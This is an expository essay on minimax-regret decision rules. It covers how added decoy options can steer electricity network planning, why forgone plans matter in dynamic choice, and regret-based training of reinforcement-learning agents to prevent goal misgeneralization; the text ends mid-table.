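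The influence of unchosen options is easier to defend when the menu is the set of options that are actually feasible. The defence appeals to what was attainable, so it doesn't extend to a list of candidates that differs from the feasible set. If C was feasible all along but the planner's staff left it off the list, then A's true shortfall in state 2 was always 12, and choosing A because the list made it look like 5 was an error by the defenders' own standard. If C was listed but never feasible, the error was switching to B, since nobody could have obtained the 12. A defender of minimax regret therefore has to insist that the planner calculate regrets from the feasible set, even when the list of candidates is longer or shorter.

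## Adding options to steer a decision: electricity network planning

Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide which reinforcements to the high-voltage network should go ahead. The companies that own the network propose many of these projects, so some of the options come from parties with an interest in the decision.

### How least worst regret worked

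The annual exercise was called the Network Options Assessment. National Grid's *Network Options Assessment Report Methodology* (2015) set it up as a licence duty, with the first report due by 31 March 2016. The operator, then part of National Grid, is now the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The assessment tested proposed projects against a few scenarios for future generation and demand, without assigning probabilities to them.

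In the procedure described in NESO's *Options Assessments* (2025), a market model forecasts the cost of running the system with different combinations of projects under each scenario. Most of the benefit of a new line comes from lower constraint costs, which are the costs of turning some generators down and others up when the network can't carry the scheduled power. The model covers 20 years, and the operator repeats the final year's figures to fill out a 40-year asset life. The operator then discounts everything to present values and adds the capital costs. This gives the best set of projects for each scenario and the best year to deliver each project.

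If a project's best delivery year is the earliest possible one in every scenario, the operator recommends going ahead at once. If that is true in only some scenarios, the project goes to the regret calculation, which compares delivery on the earliest date with delivery up to three years later. NESO illustrates this with two projects and three scenarios, with costs in millions of pounds:

| Decision | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest regret |
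|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project now, second later | 149 | 100 | 145 | 102 |
| Second project now, first later | 98 | 65 | 140 | 51 |
| Both now | 200 | 98 | 135 | 153 |
| Both later | 47 | 68 | 150 | 15 |

The lowest costs in the three scenarios are 47, 65 and 135. Delaying both projects has regrets of 0, 3 and 15, so it wins. (NESO's table gives the first row a regret of 5 in scenario 3, where subtraction gives 10, but this doesn't affect the result.) If a recommendation depended on a single scenario, the operator's analysts looked into that scenario and could downgrade the project.

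### What has replaced it

In September 2016 the regulator, Ofgem, feared that using least worst regret with one scenario, Gone Green, could lead to false positives, and asked the operator to review the method, according to the review on NESO's website. In 2020/21 the operator tried a weighted version, which multiplies the regrets in each scenario by a weight and shows how changing the weights affects which option wins. From 2021/22 it used this version to help its committee discuss marginal projects, according to that year's methodology on NESO's website.

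NESO then commissioned a study of alternatives for its new Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP). The resulting report, *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), appeared in February 2025 and recommended robust Bayesian analysis. This method assigns probabilities to the scenarios, finds the option with the lowest expected cost, and repeats this for many different sets of probabilities. A month later, the methodology for a transitional plan still prescribed least worst regret.

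The new plan drops the regret calculation. Under NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (2026), published in April, the operator designs the electricity network for one government-endorsed pathway of future supply and demand. Analysts filter candidate designs by net present value, rank them on four other criteria and choose from a shortlist by cost-benefit analysis. The methodology also doesn't use the consultants' method in its recommended form, since it considers alternative pathways only in optional tests. The first plan is due by the end of 2028, according to NESO's *The Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP) methodology explained* (2026).

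With a single pathway, regret and cost rank the options the same way, so adding a decoy cannot change their order. The uncertainty that the scenarios used to represent is now in the choice of pathway.

### How to build a decoy

Suppose a company wants the planner to choose option y, which is strictly the best option in some state k. According to Lemma 1 of Anderson and Zachary, adding a single option can make y the minimax regret choice. In terms of payoffs, a construction that always works when there are at least two states is:

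1. Find y's largest regret in the states other than k, and choose a number T larger than this.
2. Let the decoy pay T more than y in state k.
3. In every other state, let the decoy pay so little that its own regret exceeds T.

Adding the decoy gives y a regret of T in state k and less than T in the other states, where the best payoffs are unchanged. Every other original option has a lower payoff than y in state k, so its regret there is more than T. The decoy's regret is more than T in the other states. The rule therefore chooses y, which has the smallest maximum regret.

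This method produces option C in the previous section's table, where A has payoffs of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and B has payoffs of 4 and 5. The favoured option is B, which is best in state 2 and has a regret of 6 in state 1, so T = 7 is large enough. The decoy must then have a payoff of 12 in state 2 and less than 3 in state 1. C meets both conditions, with payoffs of −5 in state 1 and 12 in state 2.

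Anderson and Zachary's 2022 proof uses a different margin, which can be too small. Their margin is the highest cost anywhere in the table minus the largest of the scenarios' lowest costs. For A and B this gives 5, but one step of the proof needs a margin above B's regret of 6 in state 1. B still wins here, but the printed decoy can fail in other cases. Suppose x pays 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and y pays 0 and 1. The printed margin is then 1, which raises x's largest regret only to 2, while y still has a regret of 100 in state 1. With T = 101 the decoy works, so the lemma is correct even though the printed proof is not.

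Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a note written for the same NESO study, claim more broadly that adding an option with carefully chosen costs can generally make any decision the preferred one. This can't work for an option that does worse than some rival in every scenario, because its regret in each scenario will be larger than the rival's whatever options are added. But by adding one decoy per scenario, a company can get any option chosen unless some rival does at least as well in every scenario. Each decoy has the best payoff in its own scenario, a large amount T above the favoured option's, and does very badly in the others. The favoured option then has a regret of T in every scenario, and each rival has a larger regret wherever its payoff is lower than the favoured option's.

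The same tactic would work in NESO's illustration. A company that wants the second project started now could add a plan costing £100 million, £13 million and £188 million in the three scenarios. The largest regret would then be £52 million for starting the second project now, £55 million for delaying both projects and £53 million for the added plan. The planner would therefore start the second project now, although this costs £51 million more than delaying both in scenario 1 and saves only £3 million and £10 million in the other two.

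### When the options are combinations of projects

In practice a company can't add a single row to NESO's table, because the rows are combinations of decisions about projects. Proposing one more project adds a row for every way of combining it with the existing ones. Anderson and Zachary's Example 4 shows that this can also change the outcome. There are three projects, whose costs simply add up, and a negative number is a saving:

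| Project | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If nobody has proposed Z, the planner builds both X and Y. If Z is available, the planner builds only Y:

| Build | Regrets without Z | Largest | Regrets with Z | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
| X | 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 5 | 5 |
| Y | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
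| X and Y | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 3 | 3 |

The four combinations that include Z have largest regrets between 3 and 6, so the planner never builds Z. But Y and Z together would save 4 in scenario 3, where the best saving without Z was 2. This adds 2 to the regret of every combination without Z in that scenario. Building Y alone had no regret there, so its regret rises only to 2, whereas the regret of building both X and Y rises from 1 to 3.

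The company behind X therefore loses its project because someone else proposed Z, although Z has no effect on what X costs or saves. This can happen without anyone cheating, since Z is a plausible project that does well in one scenario and badly in another. A planner who gave the scenarios equal probabilities would build X and Y whether or not Z was proposed, because on average X saves 1/3, Y saves 1 and Z costs 1/3.

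How the planner groups projects can also change how many get built. Another of Anderson and Zachary's examples has two identical projects. Building one costs 3 in the first scenario and nothing in the second, while leaving it out costs nothing in the first and 4 in the second. Assessed on its own, each project goes ahead, because the largest regret is 3 for building it and 4 for leaving it out. Assessed together, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 4 for building one and 6 for building both, so only one goes ahead. When there are many proposals, NESO's 2025 procedure allows the operator to split the country into regions and assess each in isolation. Whether one or both of two such projects get built could then depend on where the operator draws the boundaries.

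### What a bidder would need

To follow the recipe, a bidder needs to know how well its favoured option and the best available option perform in each scenario, but it doesn't need every rival's figures. The operator publishes its scenarios and methodology, but the constraint savings come from its own market model, so a bidder would have to predict them.

That also limits what a bidder can fake. It supplies a design, a capital cost and a delivery date, and the model calculates most of the benefit. Understating the capital cost makes a project look better by roughly the same amount in every scenario, but a decoy has to look very good in one scenario and poor in the others. The bidder would have to find a design whose benefits are concentrated in the right scenario. Both Anderson and Zachary and Dent and colleagues warn that interested parties could game the rule, but neither describes a case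 where a company has done so. (Stan Zachary is an author of both, so the warnings are not independent.)

A decoy only has to be credible enough to get onto the list, because nobody will build it and its promised performance will never be tested. In NESO's illustration, the decoy has to cut the cost in scenario 2 to £13 million, compared with £65 million for the best existing plan, which an engineer would surely question. A less remarkable project might be enough when the leading options are close. Palmer and colleagues tested least worst regret on data representative of a past assessment, with five reinforcements and therefore 32 combinations. Raising the cost of building all five by £10 million in one scenario, or 0.04 per cent, was enough for the rule to select only four. They changed a cost rather than adding an option, but with margins that small, an added option that slightly shifted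 the benchmark could plausibly have a similar effect.

Bidders can add to the list, but they can't remove a rival's project or choose the scenarios. The operator screens proposals, can add its own under the 2026 methodology, and decides which combinations to model. The operator is therefore in the best position to steer the result.

### Screening and fixed benchmarks

Screening out weak projects doesn't necessarily keep out decoys. In the 2025 procedure, a project enters the regret calculation only if it is worth delivering on its earliest date in at least one scenario. Projects that aren't worth building in any scenario would not have changed the regrets anyway, and a decoy is designed to be the best option in one scenario. The 2026 methodology removes projects that are infeasible or provide less benefit than a comparable one. A feasibility check should catch a fictitious project, but it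 would let Z through in Example 4. A defender of minimax regret would say that Z belongs in the calculation because the planner could have built it.

A more direct check is to delete each unchosen project in turn and recalculate the regrets. In Example 4, this would show that the decision on X depends on Z, and the planner could then examine Z's figures closely. The check needs little extra modelling because the costs of the remaining combinations are already known.

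Another defence is to fix the reference set before companies submit their proposals. If the planner sets the benchmark for A and B at 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2, adding C later doesn't change the choice. C falls short of the benchmark by 15 in state 1 and exceeds it by 7 in state 2, so A still wins, with a largest shortfall of 5. The planner has to fix the benchmark's values as well as the projects in it, because otherwise a company could move the benchmark by revising the costs of a reference project.

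However, a fixed benchmark gives more power to whoever sets it. If the planner had chosen 10 and 12, B would have won. Fixing the benchmark is an improvement only if the planner has less of a stake in the result than the bidders do. The benchmark can also go out of date. If a cheaper technology arrives, the old benchmark no longer shows how close an option is to the best attainable result, which was the reason for using regret.

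### Median regret

Anderson and Zachary suggest using the median cost in each scenario as the benchmark, since one extreme option has little influence on a median. The mean would not help, because a sufficiently extreme decoy can still move it as far as necessary. Lemma 1 fails for the median. Suppose two identical rivals each have a payoff of 0 in both states, and the favoured option y has a payoff of −100 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Then y stays at least 50 below the median in state 1 whatever single decoy a company adds, and the rivals never fall more than 0.5 below it in either state.

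Median regret offers only limited protection against decoys, however. Adding two decoys that each pay −200 and 5 moves the medians to −100 and 1, which are y's payoffs. The largest shortfall is then 0 for y, 1 for the rivals and 100 for the decoys, so y wins. Any decoy payoff above 1 in state 2 would work, so the decoys don't need an extraordinary one. A planner using median regret would therefore have to consider how many proposals each company submits.

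One decoy is enough when the original menu has only two options. The decoy must have a higher payoff than the favoured option in states where the favoured option is the better of the two, and a lower payoff in states where it is the worse. The favoured option is then the median in every state, so it has no shortfall. Median regret can therefore be easier to manipulate than ordinary regret when menus are short.

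Using the median is also no better than using the mean when projects have independent costs that add up. Every combination of projects can be paired with the combination of all the projects it leaves out. The two costs in each pair lie equally far on either side of the same midpoint, so the mean and median are equal. Anderson and Zachary give an example of three such projects where the rule selects none, but selects two if the third is withdrawn.

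### Giving up regret

Decoys can't change a maximin decision, but changing the list of scenarios can, as it can with minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary show this using another of the operator's annual decisions, how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. The 2015 analysis applied minimax regret to 19 scenarios and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The two most extreme scenarios alone gave the same answer, so the other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

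They prove a general version for decisions about n continuous quantities. Under convexity conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice, whether the planner minimises the worst cost or the worst regret. There is no such limit for yes-or-no decisions about projects. In one example with three projects and five scenarios, removing any one scenario changes the minimax regret decision. In 2021, a government-appointed expert panel raised concerns about how extreme the two decisive scenarios in the capacity analysis were. Under maximin, then, a party that can't gain by adding a decoy option might still gain by getting a scenario added.

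Weighting the regrets doesn't solve either problem. If every weight is positive, a company can multiply each column of the table by its weight and build a decoy for the new table in the usual way. Dent and colleagues also object that the weights can't be interpreted as probabilities. They note that changing the weights in the capacity decision has no effect until an extreme scenario's weight is low enough for that scenario to drop out, after which the next most extreme scenarios determine the answer.

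Minimising expected cost with fixed probabilities avoids the problem, and Dent and colleagues recommend a robust Bayesian approach partly for this reason. But the version that Palmer and colleagues worked out chooses the option that is cheapest under the largest share of possible sets of probabilities, and that share depends on which other options are available. In their altered example, leaving out project D was cheapest under 57 per cent of the sets they sampled, and building all five projects was cheapest under 42 per cent. Suppose someone adds a plan that is slightly cheaper than leaving out D under sets that make up 20 of those 57 percentage points. Leaving out D falls to 37 per cent, the new plan gets 20 per cent, and building all five is now chosen with 42 per cent, although the order of the old options is unchanged under every set of probabilities. Fixing one set of probabilities,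 or averaging over the sets, would prevent this.

NESO's new method has a similar weakness in its shortlist. After the economic filter, analysts rank the remaining network designs on environment, community, deliverability and operability, and keep those that rank, for example, in the top five on all four. Suppose a design comes fifth on community impact and does well on everything else. If someone adds a design that comes first on community impact and last on operability, the older design drops to sixth on community impact. Neither makes the shortlist, even if the older design would have won the cost-benefit analysis. NESO can widen the cut-off to the top seven, which would bring the older design back, but the methodology leaves that to NESO's judgment during the appraisal.

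## Decisions over time and options already given up

A planner that acts in several steps changes its own set of options, because each step rules out plans that were available before. Under minimax regret, losing those plans can lower the best available payoff in some states, which is the benchmark for measuring regret. The planner may then abandon the plan it set out to follow.

*Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) gives a small example. Option f pays 2 in both states, g pays 4 and 1, and h pays −1 and 5. When all three are available, the largest regret is 3 for f, 4 for g and 5 for h. Suppose the planner must first decide whether to take h or give it up and choose between f and g later. It gives up h, intending to take f. Without h, however, the largest regret is 2 for f and 1 for g, so the planner takes g, even though it has learned nothing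 new and the payoffs of f and g haven't changed.

### The student and the exam

The planner could avoid this by continuing to measure regret against h. Halpern and Leung's *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allows this with two menus. M′ contains the plans still open, and M is the reference set. The rule picks the plan in M′ whose maximum regret against M is smallest.

As the planner acts, M′ shrinks. M can shrink with it, or it can keep the *forgone* plans, which were open at the start until the planner's actions ruled them out.

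Halpern and Leung's main example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play on the first and study on the second, or play on both. They describe the payoffs only by inequalities, which the following numbers satisfy. Playing is worth 8 on the first day and 3 on the second. If the exam is hard, studying on both days adds 12 to her payoff and never studying subtracts 5. If it is easy, studying makes no difference to her result.

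| Plan | Hard | Easy | Regrets on day one | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 12 | 0 | 0, 11 | 11 |
| Play, then study | 8 | 8 | 4, 3 | 4 |
| Play both days | 6 | 11 | 6, 0 | 6 |

She therefore plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. When the second day comes, she can no longer study on both days, and her choice depends on whether that plan still counts:

| Day two | Regrets, forgone plan dropped | Largest | Regrets, forgone plan kept | Largest |
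|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0, 3 | 3 | 4, 3 | 4 |
| Play | 2, 0 | 2 | 6, 0 | 6 |

If she drops the forgone plan from the reference set, she plays again on the second day. This is procrastination, because on the first day she wanted to study on the second, and she has learned nothing that explains the change. If she keeps the plan in the set, she studies as intended.

The order reverses for the same reason it did for A and B when C was added, except that here the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 12 to 8.

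Under expected utility, a student who puts the probability of a hard exam between 0.6 and 2/3 also plans to play and then study. She keeps to that plan because the comparison between the two remaining plans never depended on the third.

The explanation of procrastination depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for never studying for a hard exam were 7 instead of 5, the student would study on the second day with either reference set.

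### Why the forgone plans have to stay

Halpern and Leung prove that preferences do not reverse if the reference set keeps every plan that was open at the start and the planner learns nothing new. A plan that is among the best at one step is still among the best at any later step where it remains open. As with any fixed reference set, each plan's largest regret stays the same, so choices from M′ satisfy alpha. The result also covers rules that use several probability distributions, with or without weights.

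A regret rule that ignores forgone plans can't provide this guarantee. Consider a second student, whose textbook arrives only on the second day, so she could never have studied on both days. At the start, her largest regret is 3 if she plays and then studies, and 2 if she plays on both days, so she plans to play on both. On the second day, the two students have the same options, payoffs and beliefs, but the first planned to study and the second planned to play. A rule that considers only the plans still open selects the same action for both, so one of them must depart from her plan. Halpern and Leung make this argument with a pair of decision trees that are identical after the first move.

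### When the planner learns something

Planners usually learn something between steps. In another of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell a stock now for no gain or hold it. The price then rises by 5 or falls by 7, and he can again sell or hold until the end. Holding until the end leads to a final gain of 19 or 1 after a rise, and to a gain of 4 or a loss of 16 after a fall.

Minimax regret picks the plan to hold at first, then keep holding if the price rises and sell if it falls. This plan's largest regret is 11. Suppose the price falls. If the investor no longer counts the chance he had to sell at 0, the largest regret is 9 for holding and 11 for selling. He therefore holds, against his plan, and risks losing 16 instead of 7. If he still counts that chance, the largest regret for holding rises to 16, and he sells as planned.

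Keeping the forgone sale among the options is enough here because the investor uses no probabilities. If another choice after a fall had a smaller maximum regret, he could have included it in his original plan without affecting what happens after a rise. So reversals can arise only from ties. For example, two plans may tie at the start because they do equally badly after a rise, even though one does better after a fall.

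With several probability distributions, keeping the forgone plans is no longer enough. Halpern and Leung show this with an exam that may be short or long as well as hard or easy. In a version with simpler numbers, the student has these regrets for her second day, measured against a fixed reference set:

| | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
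| Play | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She doesn't know which of two teachers is setting the exam. Teacher 1's exam is equally likely to be hard and short or easy and long, and Teacher 2's is equally likely to be hard and long or easy and short. With either teacher, the exam has an even chance of being short, so her expected regret is 5 for studying and 6 for playing, and she plans to study.

Then she learns that the exam is hard. If teacher 1 set it, it must be short, and studying has a regret of 10. The largest expected regret is now 10 for studying and 6 for playing, so she plays. Had she learned that the exam was easy, the high regret for studying would have come from teacher 2 instead, so she abandons her plan either way. Halpern and Leung's method of reweighting the distributions by how well they predicted the evidence doesn't help, because both teachers were equally likely to set a hard exam.

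The reversal occurs because the two worst cases involve different teachers. Before she hears the news, no single teacher makes studying look bad after both pieces of news, so the risks average out. Once the news arrives, she considers only the worst teacher for that news.

Halpern and Leung's *separability* condition on beliefs rules this out. Suppose the planner calculates a plan's largest expected regret after each possible piece of news, then averages these figures using whichever of its distributions makes the average largest. Separability requires this average to equal the plan's largest expected regret calculated at the start. For studying, the average is 10 and the starting figure is 5, so the condition fails. Separability also requires any regret after a possible piece of news to add something to the average, which excludes the ties in the investor's case. A planner with only one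 distribution meets both requirements if that distribution gives every possible piece of news a positive probability.

*Rectangularity* is a related condition on the set of distributions itself, which Epstein and Schneider introduced in 2003 for the maximin counterpart of these rules. Its main requirement is that the set contain every distribution formed by combining the probabilities of the news from one member, the beliefs after one piece of news from another, and the beliefs after the other piece of news from a third. The student's beliefs fail this requirement because they include no teacher who always sets short exams and none who always sets long ones.

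Adding those two teachers removes the reversal by changing the plan. If the exam may come from a teacher who always sets short ones, studying has an expected regret of 10 from the start, so the student plans to play and then plays. To be consistent, she has to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out. This is a substantial demand if she had good reasons for ruling it out. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that beliefs are often not rectangular in practice.

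### Averaging over the data

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, propose building the mix-and-match requirement into the decision rule. They consider planners who choose in advance how to respond to each possible result of a study, and argue that minimax regret can recommend a response that hardly anyone would want to carry out once the result is known.

The first example comes from Stoye. A fair coin assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment. By chance, 1,000 get the old one, with 550 successes, and 100 get the new one, with 99 successes. The minimax regret rule for this design adds the successes under the new treatment to the failures under the old one, and selects the new treatment if the total is more than half the sample. The total is 99 + 450 = 549, which is less than 550, so the rule selects the old treatment.

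The rule is designed to limit losses in the states where they could be largest, which are those where the two success rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error below 2. Lim and Park prove that any least favourable prior for this problem that makes the rule's recommendation optimal puts all its weight on differences of about 2.3 points, regardless of the data.

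The example is extreme because a fair coin would practically never divide 1,100 people so unevenly, and there is little reason to expect a rule judged on its average performance across possible samples to handle that case well. Lim and Park found milder versions when they reanalysed an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, who told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it. Adding the 7 informed men who signed their wives up to the 15 uninformed men who did not gives 22, just under half of 46, so the minimax-regret choice is to withhold the information, even though its benefit is significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. Lim and Park found 18 subgroups with a conflict of this kind,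 16 of them only at the 10 per cent level. They searched many overlapping subgroups, so the count does not measure how common the conflict is in real data.

Under their alternative, the planner specifies a set of beliefs Q(z) for each possible result z, such as all distributions over the states inside a confidence interval. The regret of action a after result z is then

r(a, z) = max over π in Q(z) of Σₛ π(s) · [ max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s) ],

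where b ranges over the actions available after z. The planner chooses the response δ(z) to each result so as to minimise Σ_z μ(z) · r(δ(z), z), where μ(z) is the probability of getting that result. Ordinary minimax regret looks for one worst case over the whole problem before the data arrive. This criterion finds a separate worst case for each result and averages them. Each term depends only on the response to one result, so the best plan consists of the responses that the planner will still want to make after seeing the data.

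In the Saudi subgroup, a 95 per cent interval for the effect of the information runs from about −0.02 to 0.36. Over that range, the maximum regret is 0.02 for providing the information and 0.36 for withholding it, so the planner provides it.

Lim and Park derive the criterion by adding two axioms to Stoye's static ones. The first is that when payoffs depend on the data but not on the unknown state, adding an option to the menu must not change the choice among the existing options. The planner must therefore have a single probability distribution over the data. The second is that the comparison between two responses to one result must not depend on what the plan prescribes for other results. Stoye's axioms and these two all hold exactly when the planner's choices fit the formula, with a unique μ and a unique Q(z) for each result.

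A planner who adopts the criterion gives up the main attraction of minimax regret, a guarantee that holds before the data arrive and requires no probabilities. Lim and Park call their approach semi-Bayesian because it needs a probability for each result. They argue that these probabilities are easier to supply than probabilities for the underlying states, since an economist may know what studies of cash transfers tend to find without having a view on every possible effect of a transfer. If the planner can respond to each result separately, μ doesn't affect the chosen responses. The choice of Q(z) matters more, and the axioms don't determine whether it should be a 90 or a 99 per cent interval.

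The criterion also doesn't remove option-set dependence. After each result, the planner still measures regret against the available actions, so adding an action can change how the others rank. The criterion doesn't help the student in the original example either, who learns nothing between the two days and loses an option through her own choice. If she measures regret only against the options still open, she procrastinates as before.

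### Should lost options count?

Consequentialists such as Peter Hammond hold that forgone options should not influence a choice. On the second day, the student can't go back and study on the first. She can choose a guaranteed payoff of 8 or a payoff that will be either 6 or 11, and the second student has the same choice. It seems strange for them to choose differently because one of them once had an option that neither has now. Halpern and Leung cite Mark Machina's description of this view as snipping the decision tree at the current point and throwing the rest away.

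The reply is that a planner who discards forgone plans can't rely on its own plans, and can end up worse off as a result. Suppose the first student can study on the second day only if she books a tutor on the first, for a non-refundable 0.5. Playing and then studying now has a largest regret of 4.5, still below the 6 for playing on both days, so she books the tutor. The next day she discards the forgone plans and plays. She ends up with 5.5 or 10.5, depending on the state, when playing on both days without booking would have given her 6 or 11. She loses half a point in either state, as in the money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences.

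A consequentialist can avoid this loss by planning for the reversal. Economists call a planner *sophisticated* if it predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. A sophisticated student knows that if she plays on the first day, she won't study on the second, so she compares only studying on both days with playing on both. The largest regrets are 11 and 6 respectively, so she plays on both days and avoids wasting the tutor's fee. She still can't carry out the plan she would have chosen if she could commit herself.

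Hayashi's main result is that if a planner ignores forgone options and must never reverse a plan, whether because of news or lost options, then unchosen options can't influence its choices at all. A planner therefore has to give up consequentialism, reliable plans or the influence of unchosen options. Expected utility with a single distribution gives up the last of these. So the reversals are a reason to keep considering forgone options only for someone who already has a reason to use regret. In a revised version of *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) recommend their weighted rule as a practical tool and don't claim that deciding another way would be irrational.

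Keeping forgone options also raises the question of how far back to go. The student could have started a week earlier, and some people compare a job offer with what a different career would have brought, as Halpern and Leung mention. Halpern and Leung suggest giving older forgone options less weight, but this can bring the reversals back. If the student multiplies her regrets relative to the forgone plan by a weight that falls over time, she studies on the second day only if the weight is still above one half. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, model a person who compares himself with the selves he could have been, and conclude that regret might also make him too conservative or lead him to try to make up for missed opportunities.

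### What a replanning planner has to store

A planner that recalculates at every step can store the best payoff in each state instead of every forgone plan, because regret depends on those plans only through that payoff. The student needs to store 12 for a hard exam and 11 for an easy one. She also has to count what she has already gained, because the stored payoffs cover both days. If her gains so far differ between states, leaving them out can change her choice.

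If the planner uses several distributions, it also has to store them and any weights. It doesn't need the full history of observations to update the weights, because Halpern and Leung showed in their earlier paper that updating on one observation at a time gives the same result as updating on all the observations at once.

The planner has to calculate the benchmarks before it acts, which means finding the best plan for each state separately. This may take a lot of computation when there are many states. A planner that never expects to recalculate can instead store its original plan, including its response to each possible observation, and follow it. The benchmarks are useful when the planner couldn't work out every response in advance. Like the fixed benchmarks in network planning, they go out of date when a new option raises the best payoff in some state.

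Restarting the planner can also change its decision. If a new program takes over on the second day with a correct list of open options but without the stored benchmarks, it will choose to play. The original program would have chosen to study, even though both have the same payoffs and beliefs about the exam.

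## Training agents by regret: the set of policies as the menu

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error to earn more reward. It learns a *policy*, which gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every situation the agent can observe. Some researchers train an agent to minimize its largest regret across the environments it might face. The policies are then the options, and the environments are the states. The menu, which nobody writes out, contains every policy that the agent's inputs and network allow, and the agent tries only a tiny fraction of them during training.

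### An adversary that picks the levels

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of training in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In *unsupervised environment design*, a developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as a maze whose walls, start and goal can be anywhere. Each way of fixing the settings is a *level*. An algorithm decides which levels the agent trains on next.

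Dennis and colleagues matched each way of choosing levels to an older decision rule. Choosing levels at random (*domain randomisation*) corresponds to giving every state equal weight. Using an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent earns least, corresponds to maximin. This adversary tends to build mazes with no path to the goal, and the agent learns nothing from them. Using an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy corresponds to minimax regret. Regret is zero in an impossible maze, because the best policy fails there too, and in a maze the agent has already mastered.

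The best policy for a new maze is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent as a stand-in. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The agent in training (the *protagonist*) and the second agent (the *antagonist*) each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number. The protagonist learns to lower it or, in some of the experiments, simply to raise its own score.

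If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary does best by choosing the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the levels get harder as the protagonist improves. PAIRED agents solved a hand-designed test labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts and a hand-designed test maze in 18 per cent. Agents trained against the maximin adversary succeeded in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded.

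### The maximum in the formula

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected regret of a policy π in a level θ as

G(π; θ) = max over π′ in Π of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

V is the expected return (the total reward, with later rewards discounted), and Π is the set of all policies. Their training objective, *minimax expected regret*, is to find the policy π in Π that minimizes the maximum of G(π; Λ) over Λ, where Λ is a probability distribution over levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret of π under Λ. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so putting all the weight on the level where π has the most regret gives the maximum. The objective is therefore the same as ordinary minimax regret.

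The benchmark is the maximum over π′ in Π, so Π is the reference set. In the formula, the agent's own policy also comes from Π. In training, the two sets can differ because the program has to estimate the benchmark from policies it has tried or trained.

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to prevent *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always heads for that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the mouse that learned to head for the corner still runs there efficiently but doesn't find the cheese.

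Going to the corner is a *proxy goal*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. A fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

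Theorem 1 concerns the usual objective, maximising average return over the training levels, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it falls more than βC short of the best return. A policy that always pursues the proxy meets the training condition because it loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if 1 per cent of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01, β = 1) and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the best return in training can fall more than 0.5 short of the best in deployment.

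According to Theorem 2, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best average return in deployment. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy takes the level as an input, so a single policy can combine the best behaviour for each level. Its regret is zero everywhere, which means the smallest possible maximum regret is zero.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
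3. Its average regret is then at most ε however the levels are distributed in deployment. Because one policy is best in every level, average regret equals the shortfall from the best average return.

The theorem holds even if nobody knows the proxy goal. It assumes that the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels, that the reward is correct in them, that the agent observes the level, and that the adversary finds the level with the largest regret. If the adversary only comes within η of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

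The same ε sets very different requirements in the two theorems. A tolerance of 0.01 in average return allows complete failure in 1 per cent of the levels, while a tolerance of 0.01 in maximum regret allows almost no failure in any level. Exactly maximising average return would also prevent misgeneralization if every level had some chance of appearing in training, because the policy with the best average would then be the best in each level. So the theorems show that a small maximum regret is enough to prevent misgeneralization, but not that training can achieve it as easily as a good average return.

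### What the training runs found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
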